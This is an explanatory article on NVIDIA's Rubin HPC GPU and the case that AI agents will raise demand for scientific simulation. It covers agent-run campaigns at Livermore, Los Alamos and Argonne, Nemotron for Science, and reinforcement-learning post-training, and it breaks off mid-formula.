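# NVIDIA's case for AI agents in supercomputing: Rubin HPC and AI-driven science

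## What NVIDIA announced at SC26 and the terms it uses

Rubin HPC is a processor for scientific and engineering simulation. NVIDIA, the American company best known for the chips that train and run AI models, announced it on 16 November 2026 at SC26, the annual Supercomputing conference, in Chicago. NVIDIA expects it to be available in 2028. It is part of Vera Rubin, the company's platform of processors, networking and software. On its conference page, NVIDIA (2026) describes it as "a new GPU for science, engineering, and analytics".

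The same week it announced the Rubin HPC chip, NVIDIA also launched a rack of its Vera CPUs for supercomputing centres, a quantum computing project with IBM and the physics laboratory Fermilab, and Nemotron for Science, a language-model package for building research agents. Deutscher (2026) notes in *At SC26, Nvidia debuts new Rubin HPC chip, scientific research libraries* that, until Rubin HPC ships, customers can speed up their work with the software.

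NVIDIA presents Rubin HPC as hardware for AI agents. The company expects agents to propose many new materials, molecules and designs, all of which will need to be checked by simulation, so it concludes that faster simulation will speed up discovery. Readers need half a dozen terms to follow that reasoning.

### The basic terms

High-performance computing (HPC) means running large calculations, mostly simulations and data analysis, on supercomputers or clusters. A cluster is a set of computers on a fast network that share the work of one job. Researchers usually submit a job to a scheduler, a program that starts it once enough machines are free. An example of an HPC system is Doudna, the next flagship US Department of Energy supercomputer at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which will run on Vera Rubin hardware. NVIDIA lists molecular dynamics, fusion energy, drug discovery and astronomy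 among Doudna's uses.

A simulation is a program that calculates how a physical system behaves from the equations that describe it. A climate model, for example, divides the atmosphere into a grid of cells, computes wind, temperature and pressure in each cell from the values in neighboring cells, moves the clock forward a few minutes and repeats. Greater accuracy takes more computation. Halving the spacing of a three-dimensional grid gives eight times as many cells and usually requires shorter time steps.

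A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units that apply the same instruction to many numbers at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images. Twenty years ago NVIDIA introduced CUDA, a programming system that lets people use GPUs for other calculations, and many simulation codes now run on them.

A CUDA core is a general-purpose arithmetic unit in an NVIDIA GPU. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs also have tensor cores, which multiply matrices, the operation that takes up most of an AI model's running time. CUDA cores multiply matrices more slowly but can do nearly any other arithmetic, so a chip for simulation would have many of them.

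FP64, or double precision, stores each number in 64 bits and keeps about 16 significant decimal digits. The 32-bit format keeps about seven, so adding 0.00000001 to 1 in 32 bits gives exactly 1. A simulation may make small additions like that billions of times, so scientists in many fields want FP64. AI models can use much less precise numbers.

An agent is a language model that works toward a goal over many steps by calling tools such as programs, databases and job schedulers. In a materials project, it might look up known compounds, write the input file for a simulation, submit the job, read the output and pick the next compound to try.

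### NVIDIA's argument in five steps

Ian Buck, NVIDIA's vice president of hyperscale and high-performance computing, put the case in a sentence: "For agents tackling science and engineering, faster simulation means faster discovery." The company's post on X, which Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA Reveals Rubin HPC GPU With NVLink 7*, reproduces, opened with the second half of it. The reasoning underneath is longer. Two press accounts give most of it, TechSpot's *Nvidia reveals Rubin HPC, a GPU with 50,000+ CUDA cores* (2026) and a Ukrainian trade report, Компьютерное Обозрение's *NVIDIA анонсувала графічний процесор Rubin HPC для прискорення наукових та інженерних AI-агентів* (2026). Put in order, it runs:

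1. With AI agents, research teams will propose far more candidate materials, molecules and designs than people could on their own.
2. Each candidate needs a test in simulation before anyone commits to a physical experiment or a prototype.
3. Simulation programs pick scattered values out of huge datasets, so a GPU's cores often sit idle while they wait for data.
4. Rubin HPC shortens the wait, because NVIDIA is increasing the speed of data movement along with the amount of arithmetic.
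5. Simulations therefore finish sooner, agents can choose their next candidates sooner, and discoveries come sooner.

NVIDIA gives two numbers relevant to this chain, both about the chip: more than 50,000 CUDA cores and "3x the performance of Blackwell", the GPU generation before Rubin. It doesn't name the workload behind the 3x claim, and it asserts the rest of the chain without numbers.

NVIDIA expects agents to produce a flood of candidates for simulation, but it doesn't say how many a research group tests today or how many it would test with agents. The idea is plausible, since a language model can suggest a molecule in seconds while a careful simulation of that molecule may occupy a cluster for hours. It also predates the talk of agents. *Converging Simulation and AI* (2026), the abstract of an NVIDIA roadmap talk in Hamburg in June, already described generative AI proposing "candidate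 molecules or materials for high-fidelity validation". Neither version indicates how good the proposals would be. Poor ones would lengthen the queue for the supercomputer without leading to discoveries. An agent with good judgement might reduce the number of simulations needed per discovery by skipping hopeless cases, which is the opposite of what NVIDIA forecasts.

Not every candidate needs a full simulation. The Hamburg abstract also mentions surrogates, trained models that approximate a simulation's output with a fraction of the computation. If a team has 10,000 candidates and a surrogate discards 99% of them, only 100 need full simulations. The saving is smaller than it looks, though, because the surrogate needs training data, which the same abstract says comes from traditional solvers. More candidates probably do mean more simulation, but the ratio is unknown, and a buyer would want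 to know it.

NVIDIA's claim about idle cores, the most technical of the five, fits a lot of code, but not all of it. TechSpot reports that the company sees the same pattern in climate modelling, engineering simulation, genomic analysis and financial risk work: a program pulls a few scattered values from a large dataset, calculates, and repeats. But three days before the launch, NVIDIA's own engineers wrote on its *Data Center / Cloud* blog that many simulations, "from molecular chemistry to materials science", spend most of their running time on dense, high-precision matrix arithmetic. To multiply two n × n matrices, a processor performs about 2n³ operations on 2n² input numbers, using each number in n multiplications. When n is 1,000, the chip can use each value it fetches 1,000 times, so its cores need to wait for data much less.

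Both descriptions can be true of different programs. The difference is awkward here because NVIDIA expects agents to propose candidate molecules and materials in bulk, and its engineers name chemistry and materials science as heavy users of dense matrix arithmetic. For codes in those fields, the rate of FP64 calculation may matter more than quick access to scattered data.

Buck described the simulations in the last step as ones that "agents use to test ideas and guide their next steps". If an agent needs one result before it can choose the next run, each hour saved on simulation shortens the loop by an hour. But research has other delays. Jobs can wait in the scheduler's queue, and someone still has to make and measure a promising compound in a laboratory. NVIDIA doesn't estimate how much of a project's time goes to simulation, so readers can't calculate how much sooner a project would finish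 with a threefold speed-up. Deutscher reports one before-and-after time from the launch, for cuPhoton.xBeam, a software library for black-hole observations that cut a month of data analysis to eight minutes. That figure is for an analysis task and doesn't show how the new chip performs.

### Where the phrase "agentic HPC" comes from

On the day of the launch, the technology site Tom's Hardware published Kampman's (2026) news analysis, *Nvidia announces Rubin HPC GPU with 'record number of CUDA cores'*. Kampman wrote in the headline that the chip "accelerates agentic HPC workloads".

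That wording appears to be the site's own. NVIDIA's SC26 page never uses "Agentic HPC", only "AI-driven scientific workflows" and "agentic AI for science". "Agentic science" appears there once, in the title of a talk by Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory. The closest match to the headline is a talk by NVIDIA engineer Jeff Hammond on "Agentic AI for HPC Development". Its case study is MPI, the standard that machines in a cluster use to exchange messages, so the talk seems to be about agents that help people write supercomputing software rather than agents that run simulations.

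NVIDIA used similar language in earlier material. In June its blog ran a post about "Agentic Scientific AI" at Los Alamos National Laboratory, alongside *From Materials Simulation to Experimental Astronomy*. Its platform page promises "automated scientific discovery and agentic AI" from a board that joins four of the current Rubin GPUs to two Vera CPUs. In this material, "agentic" describes the AI or the science, and HPC is the infrastructure that supports them.

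"Agentic HPC" is still a useful label for HPC work in which agents choose, launch and interpret simulations and analyses, but it can mislead readers into expecting a new kind of calculation. The routines NVIDIA wants to speed up with Rubin HPC are sparse matrix operations, stencil computations (the neighbouring-cell arithmetic of a climate model), sorting, and reductions, which combine many numbers into one. Scientists ran all of these long before language models existed, and a stencil computation follows the same steps whether a person or an agent submits the job. The agent's own reasoning is a separate workload that runs on a language model, and Lilly describes Rubin HPC as a chip for simulation and engineering calculation more than for AI models. None of the features NVIDIA has disclosed is specific to agents, so a climate modeller who has never used one could want the chip just as much.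 Agents are part of NVIDIA's argument because it expects them to increase demand for these calculations.

### What NVIDIA disclosed and what it left out

The specification sheet is thin, which is unsurprising two years before the chip ships, and leaves out most of what an HPC centre would use to decide on a purchase. TechSpot identifies gaps in the memory, FP64 and interconnect figures, and *Nvidia Rubin HPC targets scientific simulation* (Peddie, 2026) adds power and price to the list.

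| Property | What NVIDIA has disclosed |
|---|---|
| CUDA cores | More than 50,000 on a single GPU |
| Handling of scattered data | "Sparse data acceleration", without figures |
| Connection between GPUs | Seventh-generation NVLink, without a bandwidth |
| Overall speed | "3x the performance of Blackwell", workload not named |
| Availability | Expected in 2028 |
| Memory capacity | Nothing |
| Memory bandwidth | Nothing |
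| FP64 rate | Nothing |
| Power consumption | Nothing |
| Price | Nothing |

The firmest detail is the core count of more than 50,000 CUDA cores, at least 74% above the present Rubin GPU's 28,672. NVIDIA has not explained how it will fit them in. Large GPUs now consist of several dies, separate pieces of silicon in one package. The present Rubin has two, with 14,336 CUDA cores each. Three such dies would fall short of 50,000 and four would give 57,344, which fits Kampman's reading that the number implies a four-die layout. TechSpot also considers several dies likely but finds no sign of them in the picture NVIDIA released. This calculation holds only if NVIDIA reuses the present die. A new die that traded some tensor cores for CUDA cores could reach the total with fewer dies.

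HardverFokusz.hu's *NVIDIA Rubin HPC GPU* (2026), a short Hungarian news item, describes a chip with eight sites for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in the same package. It also reports that each server tray holds two "Superchips" with more than 100,000 cores each, which implies two GPUs per Superchip and four per tray. The number of memory sites isn't enough to work out capacity or bandwidth, since both also depend on which generation of HBM NVIDIA uses.

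The missing memory bandwidth figure weakens NVIDIA's case more than any other blank in the table. NVIDIA says the chip will keep its cores supplied with data, and publishing the figure would let outsiders begin to check that claim. If the core count and memory bandwidth both rise by 74%, each core gets data at the same rate as before. A program limited by memory bandwidth would finish sooner, but the cores would sit idle for about the same share of the run. To reduce that share, NVIDIA has to raise bandwidth faster than the core count or waste less of it, which may be the purpose of sparse data acceleration.

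The missing FP64 rate matters for the dense matrix codes of chemistry and materials science. It also matters commercially because AMD, NVIDIA's main rival in data-centre GPUs, promoted much stronger double-precision performance in its own chip at the same conference. NVIDIA has not said whether Rubin HPC will give more of its silicon to native FP64 arithmetic.

A laboratory planning a machine around Rubin HPC today has only a core count, two feature names and a year to work from, and NVIDIA's plans for 2028 could still change. According to HardverFokusz.hu, NVIDIA confirmed at the same conference that it had cancelled Rubin CPX, another specialised GPU it had announced. TechSpot also mentions reports that the company has scaled back its original four-die design for Rubin Ultra.

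## How an AI agent runs a simulation campaign

NVIDIA forecasts rising demand for simulation on the assumption that researchers will use AI agents to run simulation campaigns, as several national laboratories have already tried. A simulation campaign is a planned series of simulations that tests many candidates or settings for one research question. Without an agent, researchers write scripts to create input files, submit jobs and collect output, then read the results and decide what to run next. An agent takes over some or all of that work.

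*Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Design Exploration on High Performance Computing* (Menon, Jekel and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, gives one of the fullest accounts of a simulation campaign run by AI agents. It describes MADA, a team of language-model agents for fusion research. In the kind of fusion Livermore studies, lasers crush a small fuel capsule. Ripples that grow where two of the capsule's materials meet can stop the fuel from igniting, so MADA looks for shapes and conditions that keep them small.

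Jon Belof, the physicist who leads the project, expects a change of scale much like the one NVIDIA predicts. *LLNL touts AI agent to help with fusion target design* (Buntz, 2025) reports that Belof argues designers who now compare three or four capsule concepts could examine hundreds or thousands. This is also a forecast, but Belof uses supercomputers rather than selling them. MADA's published tests ran on Tuolumne, a Livermore machine built with AMD chips, so the method doesn't depend on NVIDIA hardware.

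### One cycle, from goal to laboratory

A full cycle has ten steps, though many systems skip some of them.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Hardware | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Goal | A scientist's description, with limits on each setting | A task the software can act on | GPU (language model) | The scientist forgot to state a constraint |
| 2. Hypothesis | The task and earlier results | A trait or range worth testing | GPU (language model) | No available tool can test the idea |
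| 3. Candidates | The hypothesis | A list of molecules, shapes or settings | GPU for a generative model, CPU for plain sampling | Nobody can make the molecules |
| 4. Screening | The list | A shortlist | Usually GPU (surrogate) | Bad predictions for unfamiliar candidates |
| 5. Input files | The shortlist and a method | Files for the simulation program | GPU (language model), CPU (tools) | Valid files, wrong physics |
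| 6. Submission | The files and a request for machines | A job in the queue | CPU | Too little time or memory |
| 7. Running and repair | The job | Raw output and logs | GPU or CPU (solver), CPU (status checks) | Crashes and expired time limits |
| 8. Extraction | Raw output | A few comparable numbers | Mostly CPU | A bad run counts as a result |
| 9. Next choice | Ranked results | A new batch, or a decision to stop | GPU (language model) | The search settles too early |
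| 10. Laboratory | The best few candidates | Measurements | People or robots | The real material behaves differently |

MADA's first test covered most of this table. The user described the problem in plain English and gave the allowed range of four design parameters. One agent built the mesh, the grid of cells on which the simulation runs. A second picked 20 starting designs by Latin hypercube sampling, which cuts each parameter's range into 20 slices and uses every slice once. A third submitted the 20 jobs. All the simulations ran at the same time, so the batch took only as long as a single simulation, about 20 minutes. The second agent then ranked the results and chose 20 more designs close to the best one.

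After two rounds and roughly 40 minutes, the design score had improved from 4.1 to 3.7 (lower is better), a modest 10% gain. A well-written script could have run the same two rounds. Menon and colleagues emphasise the labour saved. They estimate that an expert would typically need days for a comparable study, though they didn't time one.

The language model does only part of an agent's computing. NVIDIA says the CPU handles the tool calls, code execution, data processing and analysis that the model initiates. It also reports that its Vera CPU ran the workloads of URSA, Los Alamos National Laboratory's agent software, seven times as fast as the CPUs in the laboratory's Crossroads supercomputer. Rubin HPC would mainly speed up steps 7 and 8.

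### Screening with a surrogate model

For its second test, the Livermore team replaced the simulation with a surrogate, a neural network that researchers had trained on 1,024 full simulations. Each simulation modelled a copper plate hitting a copper target at two kilometres per second. Four numbers describe the shape of the target's far surface, and some shapes throw out a long jet of metal. The network predicts the result for a new shape in about 10 milliseconds, while a full simulation takes about 30 minutes, or 180,000 times as long.

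The network's average error was under 5% on designs the researchers had kept out of its training data. Its error may be much larger on designs unlike any in that data. Menon and colleagues therefore recommend using the network to find promising regions and full simulations to check the best candidates there.

Most of the running time needed to build a surrogate goes into generating its training data. At 30 minutes each, 1,024 simulations take 512 hours of running time. In all five attempts to find the shape with the smallest jet, the agent reached the best answer in under 40 evaluations. Forty full simulations would have taken 20 hours, about a twenty-fifth of the time needed for the training data. Building a surrogate from scratch would waste time for a single search like that one, but it saves time when a search needs thousands of evaluations or a team can reuse the same network repeatedly.

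Buntz reports that the Livermore team ran tens of thousands of fusion simulations in single studies and reused the output to train PROFESSOR, a model that instantly redraws a capsule's implosion when a designer changes the capsule's shape. Groups can also share the expense of running simulations. Los Alamos National Laboratory contributed to Open Molecules 2025, a Meta-led collection of molecular simulations for training AI models, according to the laboratory's *Los Alamos contributes to unprecedented dataset to train AI models* (2025).

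Surrogates therefore change both when and how much a laboratory needs its supercomputer. The laboratory needs a large block of simulation before screening starts, then a smaller amount for the candidates that pass.

### Writing inputs, running jobs and reading results

Next, the agent must turn each surviving candidate into input files for a simulation program. This was easy in MADA's first test, where a tool only had to insert new numbers into a text file of settings, but it is more error-prone in quantum chemistry.

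Dawson, Beal and colleagues (2026), in *LARA-HPC*, work with density functional theory (DFT), a method that calculates the energy of a molecule or solid from the density of its electrons. Suppose an agent wants the energy needed to split a water molecule into separate atoms:

energy to split = E(O) + 2 × E(H) − E(H₂O)

That takes three calculations, which must all use the same approximations. The agent also has to set up each atom correctly. A free oxygen atom, for example, has two unpaired electrons. If the agent treats all its electrons as paired, the program may finish without reporting an error, and the subtraction will give a plausible but wrong number.

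The LARA-HPC system tries to catch mistakes with a dry run, in which the simulation program reads and checks the input, reports the resources it would need and stops before the full calculation. Any errors go back to the language model, which corrects the files and tries again. In the developers' experiments, dry runs exposed incorrect function calls, missing inputs and inconsistent physical settings. They probably can't catch every mistake, because settings can be consistent and still be wrong for the scientific question.

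Submitting a job is more routine. In *ChatAtom* (2026), a system for simulating the motion of atoms, an agent fills in a fixed template for the batch script, a short file that lists the machines a job needs, its time limit and the program to run. The agent then creates a folder on the remote cluster, copies the files across and submits the job.

Some runs will fail. MADA's job agent queries the scheduler for the number of runs that are waiting, running, complete or failed. The coding agent in *El Agente Forjador* (2026), a system for quantum simulation, goes further by reading the logs and debugging its own scripts until the whole series completes. A completed series can still give a wrong answer, and on a shared supercomputer each new attempt may have to queue again. Dawson and colleagues argue that trial and error can work on a local workstation but is unproductive on an HPC system.

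When a run ends, the agent has to reduce its output to something it can compare. *ChatAtom* has a separate analysis agent that can calculate how a simulated material stretches under stress and count the defects in its crystal structure. In MADA's third test, a heavy fluid pushed into a lighter one, and the agents scored each run by how much the two had mixed:

Q = (1/A) ∫ 4α(1 − α) dA

Here A is the area of the simulated region and α is the fraction of heavy fluid at each point. Where only one fluid is present, α is 0 or 1, so the point adds nothing to Q. In an even mixture, α is 0.5 and 4α(1 − α) equals 1. Q ranges from 0 for fully separate fluids to 1 for complete mixing. The agents looked for low values.

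### Workflow, optimiser and agent

Software can choose the next run in three ways. A fixed workflow follows steps that a person set in advance. An optimiser picks the next settings by applying a mathematical rule to the results so far. An agent can change the plan itself, for example by adding a study nobody asked for.

*The (R)evolution of Scientific Workflows in the Agentic AI Era* (Shin, Souza and colleagues, 2025) expresses the distinction mathematically by treating any campaign as a state machine M, with a set of stages S and a rule δ for moving between them.

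- **Fixed workflow:** δ: S × Σ → S. The next stage depends only on the current stage and the incoming data or event, Σ.
- **Optimiser:** δ* = arg min J(δ). The system looks for the rule with the lowest cost J.
- **Agent:** M′ = Ω(M, C, G). An operator Ω replaces the whole machine with a new one, M′, in light of the context C and the goals G, which can themselves change.

Their full scale has two more levels, for systems that react to feedback and systems that learn from past runs. More flexible systems are harder to verify. A team can check a fixed workflow before running it, but Shin and colleagues call verification undecidable for a system that rewrites its own plan, meaning that no general procedure can determine in every case whether the system will behave as intended.

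In MADA's third test, the agent changed its plan based on early results. Each simulation had ten settings, eight of them continuous quantities and two of them whole numbers that fixed the pattern of ripples between the fluids. After 200 runs spread across all ten settings, the two best designs had different ripple patterns, (4,3) and (6,2). The agent proposed refining each design with its own pattern, using 1,000 runs for one and 420 for the other. It also proposed two smaller studies that swapped the patterns, to find out whether the patterns or the other settings explained the good scores.

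One of the swaps produced the best design of the 1,800-run campaign, though it got only 60 of the 1,600 follow-up runs, the smallest share. The design's Q was 0.0179, against 0.0202 and 0.0204 for the two refinements. The other swap did worse than the original designs. Menon and colleagues correctly conclude that refining the early leader would have missed the winning design. But an optimiser that treated the ripple pattern as another variable could have tried the same combination, and the team didn't run one on this problem.

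*URSA* (Grosskopf, DeBardeleben and colleagues, 2025) compares a Los Alamos agent of the same name with a Bayesian optimiser. Both had to design a five-layer fusion capsule for the highest neutron yield, using a one-dimensional simulation code called Helios. The optimiser fits a statistical model to the runs so far, then picks a point that looks either promising or uncertain. The agent found near-optimal designs in fewer than ten simulations, while the best of the Bayesian searches that began with ten random points needed 47.

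Unlike the optimiser, however, the agent could draw on existing knowledge. Its instructions pointed to published design principles, it could search the web, and its language model had learned some fusion physics in training. The result is good evidence that prior knowledge reduces the number of simulations needed, but weaker evidence that flexible planning does. The agent's advantage would probably be smaller in a field with little published work.

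Agents can also stop too soon. When the Livermore team asked for the copper shape with the largest jet, the agent settled on a score of 277 and suggested that this might be close to the maximum, but it had missed the global optimum.

People still supervise most of these campaigns. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) ranks chemistry systems by the largest feedback loop they can reliably complete without a person, from assistants and fixed workflows at level 1 to agents that set the scientific agenda at level 4. At Livermore, early trials of full autonomy wasted computing time on badly conceived runs. MADA now requests approval before it launches a follow-up study.

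### How agents reach a supercomputer

A language model produces text, so other software must turn that text into jobs. Many of these systems use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to tools. An MCP server gives the model a list of functions, each with a description and the inputs it accepts. The model outputs a structured request, such as running a program on four machines for two hours. The server carries out the request and returns the result, or an error message that the model can act on. Menon and colleagues found that writing the servers was the main effort in connecting agents to Livermore's software, although one scheduler server worked with both of their simulation codes.

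Laboratories differ in how much freedom they give the model. Dawson and colleagues connect MCP to remotemanager, a Python package that submits jobs to remote machines. For Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, a person writes the batch script and leaves a few blanks, such as the number of machines. The agent can fill in the blanks but can't alter the rest, and it has no command-line access. Remotemanager needs only the login, file transfer and scheduler commands that every user has, so the computing centre doesn't have to install anything special. URSA's execution agent has much more freedom. It writes files and runs system commands, but a language model first checks each command for safety.

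Menon and colleagues report that agents make fewer mistakes with narrow tools. Dawson and colleagues agree that such tools are safer, but point out that an agent limited to ready-made tools can do only what their designers foresaw. A chemist who sees an odd result may want to switch approximations, tighten the grid or treat the electrons differently, and the number of tools needed to cover every combination grows quickly. As a compromise, LARA-HPC lets the model write new simulation code but requires that code to pass the dry run and go through the restricted submission system. *ASCEND* (2026) proposes adding an explicit check against each computing centre's rules that doesn't rely on the model's knowledge of them.

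Some campaigns need several supercomputers at once. *Empowering Scientific Workflows with Federated Agents* (Kamatar, Pauloski and colleagues, 2025) describes Academy, a system built for this purpose at the University of Chicago and Argonne National Laboratory. In the paper, an "agent" is any program that can act on someone's behalf, whether or not it contains a language model. Each Academy agent has a mailbox that keeps its messages while it is offline, as happens when a supercomputer closes for maintenance or a job runs out of time. Each agent also has its own login identity, and the user can revoke its access. So far, permissions only control whether an agent can communicate at all.

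The team tested Academy on a search for metal-organic frameworks, porous crystals that can capture carbon dioxide. Six agents divided the work among Argonne's Aurora and Polaris supercomputers and a research cloud. One Aurora node (a single computer in the system) could check the stability of 10.73 candidates a minute. The next stage used a quantum chemistry program that the team couldn't build on Aurora, so it ran on Polaris, where one node handled 0.85 candidates a minute. One Polaris node can keep up with one Aurora node only if the stability check rejects at least about 92% of candidates.

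The 60-minute limit on quantum chemistry jobs on Polaris also caused interruptions. When a job expired, any unfinished calculation was lost, and the agent had to request a new job and restart it. A faster processor would let more calculations finish within the hour, but it wouldn't remove the limit.

### Los Alamos's search for a molecule to carry actinium

Targeted alpha therapy treats cancer with radioactive atoms such as actinium-225, which kill nearby cells. The atoms travel to the tumour inside a chelator, a molecule that binds a metal atom. If the chelator releases the atom too early, the radiation harms healthy tissue. Chemists know of very few chelators that reliably hold metal atoms this large.

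NVIDIA's *Pioneering AI Co-Scientists for Fusion Research and Cancer Treatment* describes how Los Alamos searches for better ones:

1. Llama Nemotron Super 1.5, an NVIDIA language model, receives a description of the problem and a list of the hypotheses it has already tested. It proposes the most promising one to test next, including the traits a good molecule should have.
2. GenMol, an NVIDIA model that generates drug-like molecules, produces examples to test the hypothesis.
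3. Architector, a Los Alamos program, builds three-dimensional structures of each molecule around the metal atom.
4. The Venado supercomputer runs quantum chemistry on the structures to predict their key properties, including how strongly they bind the atom.
5. The results go back to Nemotron, which uses them to judge the hypothesis and choose another.

Suppose the hypothesis is that molecules with a larger ring bind actinium more strongly. GenMol would generate large-ring molecules, and the calculations would show whether they do. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *ArtIMis*, a page about the programme behind this work, mentions "A/B group sampling", which suggests that GenMol also makes a comparison group without the trait. A failed hypothesis is useful too, because it leads the model to avoid a whole family of molecules.

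The first two steps run neural networks, which run well on GPUs. Venado has both combined CPU-GPU chips and CPU-only chips, and NVIDIA doesn't say which ran the quantum chemistry.

Errors can enter before Venado starts. A flexible molecule can wrap around a metal atom in several ways. Architector generates plausible arrangements and ranks them with physics-based and data-driven methods, according to the Richard P. Feynman Center for Innovation's *Technology Snapshot*. If it misses the arrangement that forms in reality, even an accurate quantum calculation will describe the wrong structure.

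NVIDIA reports that the joint team has found molecules with improved binding to actinium. It gives no figures, describes no laboratory test, and lists feasibility, delivery and safety as future work. The claim is therefore about calculated binding. A useful chelator must also stay stable and selective inside the body.

The system NVIDIA calls an agent runs its steps in the same order every round. The language model chooses what to test but, by NVIDIA's description, never skips a step or tries another method. That makes the system closer to an optimiser that uses a language model to pick the next test than to an agent. Its advantage over an ordinary optimiser is that a chemist can read each hypothesis and see why the search moved.

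The published loop also has no surrogate between GenMol and the quantum chemistry, possibly because so few binders are known that there is little experimental data to train one on. A related project with several Los Alamos scientists had more data. Zhang, Summers and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Large Language Models for Automated Discovery of F-Element Extractants*, looked for molecules that separate americium from europium, two metals with very similar chemistry. Their agent proposes molecules, and a model trained on experimental data ranks them. Human experts approve the promising ones before the quantum calculations begin. The team reports several new molecules with higher predicted selectivity than a standard extractant. In a talk on the same line of work, Schrier (2026) says the agent also checks a database to confirm that each molecule is new, and estimates its solubility and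 how hard it would be to make.

These two projects suggest that NVIDIA's expectation of more simulation applies best to fields with little data, where teams have no easy way to discard weak candidates.

The actinium loop ends at the supercomputer, but another project described by Los Alamos National Laboratory continues into the laboratory. Models trained on decades of experimental data propose new alloys, and a screening step removes those that would be hard to manufacture. Robots then make coin-sized samples and test their strength, and the measurements go back into the models. The description includes no physics simulation, so NVIDIA's assumption that every candidate needs one doesn't hold everywhere. Lila Sciences, an American company with automated laboratories, says in *Building the agent-driven era of science with NVIDIA BioNeMo agent toolkit* (2026) that it also lets agents design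 batches of experiments, run them and learn from the results.

### Analysing data while an instrument runs

Supercomputers also process measurements, sometimes during the experiment. The ATLAS detector at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, detects far more proton collisions than it can store and normally rejects over 99% of the data. The A-GHOST research project runs AI on data that ATLAS would otherwise discard, to catch signals that physicists would miss. NVIDIA supplies DAQIRI, the networking software that streams the data into the analysis programs.

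GPUs analyze a continuous stream of detector readings and pick out a much smaller set of collisions worth a closer look. The main danger is that the detector will produce data faster than the system can save it, and some will be lost for good. The workflow is fixed and includes a trained model. Bunches of protons cross in ATLAS about 40 million times a second, so a language model that takes a second to answer couldn't judge each crossing. An agent might still be useful for slower work, perhaps reviewing the selected collisions and suggesting new settings for the next run.

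Kamatar and colleagues used Academy to process images from a pair of spectrographs, instruments that split light into its colours, on the Magellan telescopes in Chile. Astronomers remove the marks left by cosmic rays by subtracting several images of the same patch of sky. This works only if the images line up, and the optics shift slightly as the temperature changes. The earlier software tried a grid of possible alignments for each pair of images. Now each spectrograph has an agent that stores recent alignments and starts its search from them, which is faster and leaves less noise in the processed images.

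These agents are small programs with a memory, and the work doesn't require a language model. The team suggests that future versions could run at the telescope, use temperature readings and help astronomers decide where to point it next.

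## The software and models NVIDIA offers to scientific agents

Laboratories can't use Rubin HPC until 2028, but NVIDIA already offers software for most steps of a simulation campaign. Its Nemotron language models can do the reasoning, such as choosing a hypothesis or interpreting a result. CUDA-X, its collection of GPU libraries for science, analytics and AI, does the heavy calculation. Much of this software is free, which helps NVIDIA sell hardware.

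Laboratories still need an agent to combine NVIDIA's life-sciences tools. In *NVIDIA Announces BioNeMo Agent Toolkit with traction from nearly 50 partners*, Buntz (2026) quotes Kimberly Powell, the company's vice president of healthcare: "We're not even building agents." Someone else has to supply the harness, the program that connects a language model to its tools. Powell compares the harness to an operating system. It tracks the workflow, stores what happened in earlier steps and enforces limits on what the agent may do.

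### Nemotron for Science

On the same day it announced the chip, NVIDIA launched Nemotron for Science, which it describes as a bundle of a language model, scientific evaluations, a chemistry dataset and recipes for further training. The model, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, came out a month earlier and was first aimed at businesses. NVIDIA (2026) introduced it with the example of an agent that reads a document, checks information across sources and follows company policy.

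According to Deutscher, the model has 124 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, with about a tenth active at a time. gen-ai.news' *NVIDIA Releases Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, a 120B Open Multimodal Agent Model* (2026) gives rounder figures of 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active. The model uses a mixture of experts, a design that splits much of the network into sections and sends each piece of text through only a few of them. It therefore does about as much arithmetic per word as a 12-billion-parameter model, but the computer still has to hold the whole network in memory. The 124 billion parameters take up 248 gigabytes at 16 bits each, or about 62 gigabytes at four bits. gen-ai.news reports that a four-bit version runs on a single DGX Spark, NVIDIA's desktop AI computer. A laboratory with confidential data could therefore keep both the model and the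 data in the building.

The model accepts images as well as text, and up to about a million tokens (word fragments) at once, which is useful for an agent that has many pages of simulation logs to read. In a standard language model, attention layers compare each new token with all the earlier ones, so the work per token grows with the length of the text. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's technical report on the previous version, describes a model that combines attention layers with Mamba layers, which carry forward a fixed-size summary of the earlier text. Deutscher reports that the new model also uses Mamba-2.

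Agents can make thousands of model calls over several hours, and NVIDIA argues that routine calls account for most of the cost and delay. Nemotron is cheap to run. ModelIndex.ai's *Nemotron 3.5 Super VL API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed five hosting companies in October, the cheapest at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens. At those prices, a campaign of 5,000 calls, each with 20,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, would cost $12, of which $10 is for input. The cheapest host limits each call to 262,000 tokens, about a quarter of the model's maximum.

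NVIDIA (2026) compares the accuracy of four models on 11 science benchmarks and reports that Nemotron ranks first on seven. Nemotron scored 75.9 on ChemBench and 39 on ether0, both chemistry tests. These are NVIDIA's own results. They measure scientific question answering, which is only part of what an agent does, and a model could score well on chemistry but still request too little memory for a job.

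### Training on questions with checkable answers

Post-training is further training for a model that has already learned from a large body of general text. It is the part of Nemotron for Science most useful to a specialist laboratory, because it can use the laboratory's existing results.

NVIDIA supplies one ready-made set of questions, LitmusBench v0.2. (Its tutorial calls it "Litmus-Bench V2.0", but the link leads to version 0.2.) According to NVIDIA, the set has nearly 50,000 chemistry questions based on molecular properties and experimental drug-discovery data. They cover topics such as how well a molecule dissolves and how the human body processes it. Researchers can use the set for training or testing, but anyone who does both has to keep some questions out of the training, or the model may score well by remembering answers.

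A laboratory can also write its own questions. NVIDIA's tutorial does this for drug metabolism, using MetxBioDB, a database of experimentally confirmed reactions. The model receives a starting molecule and the enzyme that acts on it, and must predict the product. For example, the enzyme alcohol dehydrogenase turns ethanol into acetaldehyde. In SMILES, a notation that writes molecules as text, ethanol is CCO and acetaldehyde is CC=O.

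The training then uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers:

1. A program converts each experimental record into a question and a known answer.
2. The model writes several attempts at each question.
3. A second program scores each attempt against the known answer.
4. The training software adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

One common version compares each attempt with the average for the same question:

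advantage of attempt i = rᵢ − r̄

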